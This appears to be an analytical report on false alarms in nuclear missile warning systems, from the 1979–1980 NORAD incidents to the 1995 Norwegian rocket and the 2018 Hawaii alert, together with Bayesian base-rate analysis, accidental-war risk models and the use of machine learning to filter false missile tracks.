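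The night call Odom received in the fall of 1979 was about a single missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had put him on a conference call at 4 a.m. on 3 October. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Under the rules, the duty officer should have opened a different call that included Brzezinski and Brown. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

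After the November alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request was refused for lack of money. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the military then spent $16 million on a test center outside the command's mountain headquarters.

### A failed chip and a helpful message

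Seven months later, warning displays again showed missiles that did not exist. In the first incident, on 28 May 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the Pentagon's alternate command center showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, and nobody raised an alert.

The main alarm came on 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes the duty controller had nonetheless sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The command's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

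*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced the fault to a chip, costing less than 50 cents, in a device that prepared messages for the other command centers. NORAD constantly tested the lines to those centers by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed a missile, so its staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other centers.

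Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

The Pentagon's duty officer then raised the call to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was "a way of terminating the incident" and of making sure everyone knew there was no threat. It was a strange choice, because such a conference also starts protective measures. The airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

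NORAD installed a software check to catch the error if it came back. Engineers also kept the computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The error returned on 6 June, and the new check failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone involved knew the system had just produced a false alarm of the same kind. NORAD rejected the data almost at once, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same afternoon, records that officers handled the incident without escalating it to that level.

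Brown was more worried this time. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to Carter, he wrote that the alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He also feared that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one, and he wanted the repairs done with as little publicity as possible.

NORAD stopped sending its line checks in the format of an attack message, so a faulty chip could no longer turn a routine message into a warning. It also added a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever one contained a missile warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again. Changing the message format was therefore more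 valuable than repairing the chip, because it would work even if engineers had blamed the wrong part.

### What Moscow and Washington told each other

The two governments are not known to have communicated while any of these false missiles were on American screens. Their exchange about the November 1979 false alarm began five days later, on 14 November, when Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message for Carter from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. In it, Brezhnev called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and expressed alarm at press reports that neither Carter nor Brown had been told at the time.

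The White House staff saw the message as political. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Colonel Odom called it the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and favored a sharp reply. NATO was due to decide in December whether to place new American missiles in Europe, and Odom feared that the Soviets would use the alarm to stir up opposition. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had good reason to worry about false alarms and called one draft of the reply "kindergarten stuff".

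The sharp version went out after Vance accidentally approved it. A mid-level State Department official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December, nearly three weeks after Brezhnev's message. The US message described Brezhnev's statements as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets replied that they had written out of "profound and natural concern" and had not been looking for an argument.

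Odom may have been right about the propaganda, but Brezhnev's specific complaint was reasonable. Senator Hart had also asked NORAD why nobody had informed the president or the defense secretary. NORAD answered that its officers had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Giving Moscow that explanation would have been more useful than calling its message unacceptable.

Soviet officials also raised the June 1980 false alarms with American officials. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko spoke to the US ambassador about them, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Edmund Muskie, the new secretary of state, about them. Muskie answered that human judgement had prevented any danger of war. His answer did not address a risk that American reporters had put to the Pentagon: Soviet officers might see bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, which American sensors would then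 detect. An unnamed defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### A rocket that Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Norway's northwest coast to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 900 miles, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Its height and range looked to Russian radar crews like those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile.

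Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch about a month earlier. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the notice never reached the officers in the warning system, and the reason remains unknown. The notice could help only if someone in Moscow passed it to the people watching the radar screens.

The alarm reached Russian President Boris Yeltsin. Officers activated the briefcases that would let Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff confer and authorize a launch. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, this is the only known case of a country activating its leader's briefcase in response to a suspected attack. After talking to advisers, Yeltsin concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after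 launch.

A former CIA official has called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) examined that claim using several sources and found that officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake and stood down. One source, a former Russian diplomat, confirmed that the alarm had reached Yeltsin's briefcase. An activated briefcase lets a president give an order, but there is no good evidence that Yeltsin considered giving one.

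A Russian officer could not safely ignore even a single rocket, because an attacker might explode one warhead high above Russia to blind its radars before the main attack. But Russia and the United States were on good terms in 1995, it was soon clear from the rocket's path that it was no threat, and no other missiles followed. The episode is strong evidence that a failure to pass on a notice can bring a false alarm to a head of state within minutes, but much weaker evidence that Russia nearly launched.

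Nobody is known to have used a hotline while the rocket was in the air. Norway and Russia later tightened their procedures for passing on launch notices, and the incident became a standard argument for launch notification agreements.

### A drill in Hawaii

The Hawaii alert began without any report from a sensor or a military command. The state's emergency management agency sent it by phone and broadcast at 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, telling people across the islands that a ballistic missile was incoming, that they should take shelter, and that this was "not a drill."

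Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 began with a drill. A supervisor played a recorded script that included the words "this is not a drill," and one employee believed it. The employee's colleagues knew it was an exercise, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). Nothing required the employee to consult them before sending the alert. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the federal finding that the agency had no procedure to stop one person from sending such an alert by mistake. A separate state inquiry, described in NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, also blamed weak management controls and poor software design.

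Thirteen minutes after the false alert, Hawaii's emergency management agency announced on social media that there was no missile, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. A correction did not reach people's phones through the alert system for 38 minutes, because the agency had not prepared a cancellation message. McGinnis (2018) told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the delay made a widespread panic worse. Regional missile crews, by contrast, have a standard message for cancelling a false report.

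The agency then began requiring a second officer to confirm an alert before it was sent. The FCC, which regulates the alert system, advised officials not to say "this is not a drill" in drills. No government is known to have contacted another about the alert. Only months before, North Korea had tested missiles that might reach the United States, so people in Hawaii had good reason to believe the warning.

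### Whether the safeguards worked

Officials who investigated the American alarms were mostly reassured. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irreversible step. They considered starting bomber engines a sensible precaution, since the aircraft would have had very little time to escape a real attack. Brown told Carter after the 1979 alarm that "the systems worked as designed". More recent defenders of land-based missiles make the same case. An opinion article in Warrior Maven calls the claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and points out that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference.

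Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, draws a different conclusion from the same incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treats them as "normal accidents", meaning failures that complicated systems will keep producing because their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee. Safeguards are also parts of the system, so they can fail or interact with other parts to cause new kinds of failure.

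Safety measures contributed to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and to the response. In 1979, NORAD was testing its computers to make them more reliable when the test data appeared as an attack. In June 1980, a message used to check that warnings could get through turned into a warning itself. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault helped cause it to recur. A conference meant to calm everyone down led to an aircraft being launched. Each measure was sensible, and Sagan's point is that a careful organization would have adopted them too.

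Sagan also argues that luck helped. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during an alarm, or the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thinks officials avoided this conclusion by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, which let them keep believing the system as a whole was sound.

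The coincidence Sagan describes is plausible. On 15 March 1980, between the two sets of alarms, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. One took an unusual path that for a time seemed as if it might end in the United States, and NORAD called a threat assessment conference. If the failing chip had put 200 missiles on the screens that day, the satellites would have detected real launches at the same time.

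*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) offers some support for Sagan from inside the government. Charles Bowsher, who ran GAO, told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false reports had not stopped. NORAD and the other command centers also processed the same data differently and could reach different assessments. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had fixed about half of the discrepancies. In June 1980, officers had realized that the data were wrong because their screens disagreed, but disagreement was a less reliable sign of a false alarm if the screens could also disagree during a real attack.

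The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen in worse circumstances. The defenders are right that officers caught every known error before anyone prepared to fire a missile, usually within minutes. But the American alarms all came in peacetime, with no ultimatum about to expire, so they show how the checks perform when nobody expects an attack. They are weak evidence of how the checks would perform in a crisis, when an attack would be most likely and officers would be most inclined to believe in one. The record is also selective, since it includes only alarms that ended well.

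The option to launch under attack entered US war plans in the late 1970s. Blair argues that it weakened an older protection, which was to wait for proof that an attack was in progress or had already landed.

Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite risk, that crews might not have been able to handle a real attack that began with a burst of false data. They noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June even after officers had decided that the data were wrong. An enemy could try to cause such confusion deliberately. Training crews to distrust strange data lowers the risk of a mistaken launch, but it also gives an attacker a reason to send false data before a real strike.

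### What stopped the alarms

A second type of sensor was the strongest protection where one was available. In 1979 and 1980, screens showed many missiles, but satellites and radars had detected none, and their data outweighed the display. This worked because some of that data reached the command centers without passing through the faulty equipment. Thule had no other kind of sensor, and in 1983 the Soviet radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until several minutes after the satellite warning. A lack of detections would have been harder to interpret if an attack had damaged the sensors or a crew had doubted that they were working.

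Officers next considered whether the size and shape of the supposed attack made sense. Petrov did not believe that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. In June 1980, American officers saw missile totals that changed erratically and missiles reported as having landed when nothing had exploded. Such reasoning catches crude errors, but it depends on guessing correctly how an enemy would attack. An officer following Petrov's rule would wrongly dismiss a single missile meant to blind the radars. The same reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, because the test data imitated a realistic attack. Software that fits scattered data into one plausible picture could remove the oddities that showed the June alarms were false.

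Political context helped people judge alarms to be false in 1960, when Khrushchev was in New York, and in 1995, when Russia and the United States were on good terms. But context is most reassuring in quiet times, when leaders are least likely to launch anyway. Chatham House uses the 1983 and 1995 alarms to compare how the security environment affects such decisions. In September 1983 the context made an attack seem more likely, and Petrov had to reject the alarm in spite of it. In Hawaii, context made a false alert easier to believe.

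Some of the officers also knew that their equipment was new. The Thule radar was days old, and the Soviet satellite system had been in service for less than a year. NORAD's computers had come into use in 1979 and were two years from their official readiness date when the test data appeared on them. Knowing that equipment is new makes people slower to trust an alarm, which helps when the alarm is false but is dangerous when it is real. This caution also fades with time. If a detection program had run for ten years without a mistake, its crew would have much less reason to question its first false alarm.

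## The arithmetic of false alarms

A warning system can detect 99 of every 100 attacks, raise no alarm on 999 of every 1,000 peaceful days, and still produce alarms that are almost all false. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate over thousands of peaceful days produces far more false alarms than real ones. People who hear that a system is 99% accurate tend to overlook the base rate, which is the frequency of real attacks among all the occasions when an alarm could sound.

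Bayes' rule, a theorem from the 18th century, gives the amount by which an alarm should change someone's belief that an attack is under way. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is happening with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4. The odds before the alarm reflect everything already known, such as the state of relations between the two countries. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alarm during an attack divided by its probability when there is no attack.

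Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and sounds a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the starting odds by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. Counting days gives the same answer. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would face one attack on average and produce about 100 false alarms.

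These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the true base rate of an event that has never happened. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford abstract on warning systems, treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and cautions that they may be "fuzzy" because the evidence for them is thin. But the conclusion holds over a wide range of probabilities. If attacks were ten times as likely as in the example, about 91% of alarms would still be false.

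### Errors that two sensors share

Suppose a radar of equal quality also reports an attack. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, meaning it is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the satellite is wrong, the odds of an attack go up by another factor of 990. The chance that the attack is real rises from about 1% to about 91%.

But suppose that whatever fooled the satellite also fools the radar 10% of the time, which engineers call a common-cause error. The radar's alarm is then only about ten times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, and the chance of a real attack is only about 9%. Independence between the sensors matters more than a small gain in accuracy. Halving both sensors' false-alarm rates would raise the 9% to just 16%, while cutting the shared errors from 10% to 1% would raise it to 47%. As long as the shared error rate stays at 10%, the radar's alarm can't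 raise the odds of a real attack by more than a factor of ten, however much the radar itself improves.

Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, also argued in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing, according to the slides *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018). In the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the shared part was NORAD's computer equipment.

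A harmless rocket creates a different problem because both sensors correctly detect it. A radar track barely helps distinguish a research rocket from an attack, since either would produce one.

A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. In the example, the radar would miss only 1% of attacks, so when it detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100.

### Why a crisis makes a false alarm convincing

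If a crisis had already put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, a single satellite alarm would raise it to about 91%. In peacetime, it would take alarms from both the satellite and an independent radar to reach that figure. The satellite's error rate is the same in both cases, but the estimated chance of an attack before any alarm is a thousand times higher in the crisis. A false alarm is therefore most convincing in a crisis, when leaders are also most likely to act on it.

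The expectation of an attack once played a similar role in American procedures. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two were positive. If intelligence analysts already expected an attack, a single false alarm from the satellites or radars could therefore be enough for high confidence.

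Bayes' rule permits this reasoning only if the expectation is well founded. An estimate of 1 in 100 by worried analysts is a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the same alarm would mean a 9% chance of attack, not 91%. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, as both sides move forces and fire missiles in exercises. If it rose tenfold, the 91% would fall to about 50%, but an officer relying on the peacetime rate would still calculate 91%.

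Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and would treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. This makes some sense because an attacker might well start by disabling the sensors. But a breakdown could then make officers more confident that an attack was under way, even though it left them with less information.

The details of an alarm can count against an attack even when tension has raised the odds of one. Petrov was in this situation when he doubted an attack by only five missiles, in effect giving that report a low likelihood ratio.

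Even if 91% is the correct probability of an attack, a president who launched on that basis would be accepting about a one-in-11 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

### Choosing a threshold

Each alarm threshold on a sensor gives a false-alarm rate and a detection rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Adjusting the threshold only moves the system along its curve, and reaching a better curve requires better evidence.

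The table shows five points on one such curve for the satellite in the example. It assumes that the scores for missiles and for other heat sources follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a day.

| False alarms | Attacks detected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 96% | 9% |
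| 1 day in 100,000 | 88% | 47% |
| 1 day in 1,000,000 | 75% | 88% |

For its alarms to be believable on their own, the satellite has to limit false alarms to one day in a million, which means missing one attack in four. Requiring an independent radar to agree gives the same false-alarm rate while still detecting 98% of attacks. If the radar repeats 10% of the satellite's errors, most of that advantage disappears. The pair would then sound a false alarm about one day in 10,000, and the satellite could nearly match that performance alone with a stricter threshold.

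The best point on the curve depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. In decision theory, an alarm is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds the odds against an attack multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If the two errors were equally harmful, a peacetime alarm would require evidence about 100,000 times as likely to appear during an attack as without one. If the alarm only makes a duty officer look at a screen, a false alarm does very little harm, so the threshold can be far lower.

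This is a reason to use several thresholds in sequence, with sensitive equipment at the lowest level and more demanding human judgements above it. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that even at the lowest level, balancing sensitivity against irrelevant detections was "a continuing problem".

### A thousand possible threats

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, published yearly NORAD figures that show how much the upper levels filtered out.

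| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Over the seven years, officers met to evaluate 999 possible threats to North America, an average of nearly three a week, rising to about five a week in 1983. Only six events, or about one for every 167 possible threats, led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. An officer who declared every possible threat false without looking at the data would have been right every time, so a long run of correct judgements is weak evidence of how a crew would handle a real attack.

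Many of these events were not equipment errors, because NORAD also monitored and recorded Soviet test launches, including those it knew about in advance. Marsh attributes the sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The last column drops to zero after 1980 partly because procedures changed. By the time of the thesis, the NORAD commander would probably halt the process if the sensor site could not confirm a launch, so an event that led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 might not have done so in 1983.

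The table also has little information about computer faults. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980. These were the faults that a comparison between sensors was least likely to catch.

Hayes found no public equivalent of the table for recent years. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Any estimate of the risk today therefore has to start from seven years of Cold War data.

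### Estimates of the yearly risk

Marsh used the counts to compare two policies. In the thesis, "launch on warning" means firing when one kind of sensor reports an attack, and "launch under attack" means firing only when both kinds do. Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as a rate of about one false alarm a year. At that rate, launch on warning could lead to an accidental war after as little as a year if the president believed weak evidence.

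For the two-sensor policy, Marsh calculated how often a second false alarm would follow the first within 27 minutes, which is the half-hour flight of a land-based missile minus the three minutes needed to fire back. The result was once in 19,467 years for land-based missiles and once in 58,400 years for submarine-launched missiles, where the window is nine minutes.

These reassuring numbers depend almost entirely on the two alarms being independent. If there is one false alarm a year and a 10% chance that the other sensor repeats it, a double false alarm would happen about once in ten years. The history also fits the assumption of independence poorly, since NORAD's own computer equipment, which handled data from both kinds of sensor, caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

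*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to reach a far more alarming conclusion: if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis. Marsh had criticized an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and for treating retaliation as automatic if officers took too long to resolve one. The second criticism has merit, since a president can always decline to fire. But Marsh's own analysis assumed peacetime, so it does not show how likely such a false alarm would be in a crisis.

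Barrett and colleagues built the most developed public model. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could combine to cause it. One branch requires a false alarm, a decision to take it to the president and a decision to launch. The model multiplies the frequency of the false alarm by the probability of each later step, then adds up the branches. Because the inputs are uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

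| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Inadvertent war between the United States and Russia would be a remote possibility at the low end but likely within a couple of decades at the high end.

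Crises account for about half of the average risk in the first row, although the model assumes they are very rare. It puts the chance of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 at between zero and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and assumes each lasts 13 to 30 days, which averages about 14 hours of crisis a year. Crises account for so much of the risk partly because the model assumes that an unresolved report from one sensor can reach the leaders during a crisis but not in calm times.

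The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had reached a national leader for a decision, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. They estimated such probabilities with a formula that first treats every value from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusts for the recorded cases. After a single case without a launch, it gives an average launch probability of one in three. That figure reflects the lack of evidence and is almost no guide to how presidents behave.

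Under the same formula, halving the number of false alarms cuts the estimated risk by less than half. A system with fewer past alarms also has fewer past occasions on which officers stopped an alarm from going further, so the estimated danger of each remaining alarm is higher.

The model also assumes that Russian warning systems and procedures are equivalent to American ones and that false-alarm rates have stayed about the same since Marsh's figures. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single number. They think their estimate of how often crises occur is probably too high, but the model leaves out many possible failures, so the total could be too low.

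The absence of a nuclear war does little to test such models. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above 8%. Extending the record to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%, still well above their average estimates.

Other estimates are near 1% a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, put the chance of deterrence failing from any cause at about that level. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years was greater than 50%, or just over 1% a year if the risk was constant. That estimate also includes wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional conflict.

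The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman's work and their false-alarm counts from Marsh's published figures. Models that share inputs can share errors, just as sensors can. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recommends the approach partly as a way to find paths to nuclear use that people might otherwise miss. Nuclear power and spaceflight engineers already use it this way, but Hellman sees significant challenges in applying their experience to deterrence.

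The models may be more useful for comparing risks than for predicting war. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the uncertainty in the result depended heavily on how long leaders have to decide, how many alarms reach a threat assessment conference, and how willing leaders are to launch. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time, reduced the median risk in the model from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The US government could test such comparisons against classified alarm records, but Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that it appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

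## Machine learning in missile detection and sensor fusion

In 2022 the US Space Force picked a project to screen out false missile tracks with machine learning. A track is a series of detections that seem to come from one moving object, and it is false if the object is not a missile. Staff were handling more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false events for every real one, according to an official account, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the software cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events.

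Cutting false tracks by 80% would leave about 240 for each real one. A track that passed the filter would be five times as likely to be real as before, but the chance would be only about 0.4%, so operators would still have to reject nearly every track they saw.

Operators already screen these tracks at their consoles and dismiss almost all of them, so an 80% cut in false tracks does not mean an 80% cut in the false alarms that could reach a president. Satellite crews handle several times as many tracks in a month as the 999 possible threats that NORAD officers met to evaluate in seven years of the Cold War. The filter probably removes the easiest cases first, and a reflection that brightened and moved like a rising missile might well get past it.

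The more likely benefit is that operators would have five times as long to examine each track, because they would have about 1,300 a month to review instead of 6,500.

Taken literally, the published figures imply only about five real events a month, but Hayes reports that a crew at Buckley might see six to 20 missiles on one quiet shift. The Space Force may use "real event" in a narrower sense. The ratio of 1,200 to one is best read as a rough sign that false tracks heavily outnumber real ones.

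### How the filter works

Kane's *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, the first official description of the software, compares it to a spam filter. The software weighs together dozens of measured features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude. A missile climbs and accelerates for several minutes. A jet using its afterburner is also hot and fast but levels off. Sunlight on a cloud may be as bright as either but hardly move. No single measurement separates all of these, so the developers used an archive of real and false tracks from the Space Based Infrared System to train the software on which combinations matter.

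Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. The Space Force wants to reduce the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still show operators a track that did not seem to be a real missile, and leave the decision to them. If the software hides a real missile, nobody can notice the mistake. Labelling the track as doubtful instead lets the operator overrule the software, but reduces the workload by less.

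The Space Force did not say how many real events the trial included, so it is hard to judge the claim that the filter discarded none of them. If the tracks had the usual mix, only about 83 in 100,000 were real. A filter that wrongly discarded one real missile in 28 on average would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 83. The developers may have included a larger share of real tracks, which would make the result more convincing.

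It is also unclear whether crews use the software. The Space Force budgeted $5.4 million and expected to accept it by March 2025, but there appears to be no public notice that it did. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would enter service in 2025. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, calls it a "concept" and says it cuts false tracks by 70%, which would leave 360 false tracks per real one.

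Some machine learning seems to be in service in the FORGE ground system at Buckley. SciTec (2025), which makes FORGE's processing software, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the new processing helps crews detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, announced the same delivery without mentioning machine learning. Stengel notes that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so machine learning that increases sensitivity at one stage may leave more false tracks for machine learning at the next stage to sort out.

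### Plumes, faulty sensors and intelligence reports

Machine learning has possible uses beyond filtering tracks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A plume's brightness changes as the engine burns, the first stage drops away and the second ignites, and the pattern varies between missile types. Operators already assign each event to a type, so software could speed up that step or warn them when an event matches no known missile. Sunlight on a cloud would be unlikely to match a missile's pattern, but a research rocket might match it closely. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that software may lack.

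Software can also learn a sensor's normal readings and flag unusual ones. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical faults caused several past false alarms. But the sensors were working during the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The software would have helped only if engineers had also used it to monitor the messages NORAD's computers sent, and even then it might have missed the realistic test data of 1979.

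The most ambitious use is to combine many kinds of data. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to do this. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for a system that combines live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data, maps and classified intelligence reports. The system should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone."

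DIU requires some useful safeguards. The software must give its reasoning, a confidence score and the source of its data, and companies must document their models and training data so the government can evaluate them. But the alerts may also feed "automated workflows", and the system will send data directly to other machines that help run military operations. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defense, where operators have seconds to assign scarce interceptors. Speed matters a good deal there, and a false alarm might only waste an interceptor. The solicitation does not set a separate standard for warnings that might lead to nuclear retaliation.

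Intelligence reports introduce a different kind of error. According to a CNN report reposted in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an analyst's chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program in spring 2026, and US forces were preparing to board the ship before officials caught the mistake. When NORAD counted intelligence equally with satellites and radars, a mistaken report like this could have supplied one of the two signs needed for high confidence in an attack.

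### Learning without examples of an attack

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so no program can learn from one. Archives contain test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. A real attack might produce hundreds of plumes at once while the attacker jammed or damaged the sensors. Developers can simulate this, and DIU favors bidders that can generate synthetic data. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and a program that recognizes every simulated attack may have learned the simulator's quirks.

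Nobody can measure how many nuclear attacks a machine-learning detector would catch. The same is true of older rules-based programs, but an engineer can read their rules and judge whether they would still hold in unfamiliar conditions.

Smaller changes in conditions also affect accuracy. The best public evidence comes from research on finding objects a few pixels wide in infrared images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained detectors on one collection of images and tested them on others. Seven existing learned detectors found 66% to 96% of the targets and wrongly marked 12 to 158 pixels per million as targets.

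One of the seven, SCTransNet, detected 96% of the targets in one collection and 72% in another. Most of that difference seems to come from some collections being harder than others, because changing only the training images moved the detection rate by less than five percentage points. Whatever the cause, the detection rate on one collection was a poor guide to the rate on another. The figures are not estimates of how a missile warning system would perform, because the tests used single images from public collections, while warning crews can follow an object over many frames.

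The move to lower orbits will change the images that American warning software has to process. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) explains why a single detector struggles with images from the ground, the air and space. In wide images the target takes up less of the scene, and a faint target can vanish when the network shrinks the image for processing. Each setting also has its own sources of false alarms. Northrop's filter was trained on data from the current warning satellites, most of which are far above the Earth. Recordings from a satellite that crosses the sky in ten minutes will look quite different, and the developers will have few of them at first.

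### When confidence scores mislead

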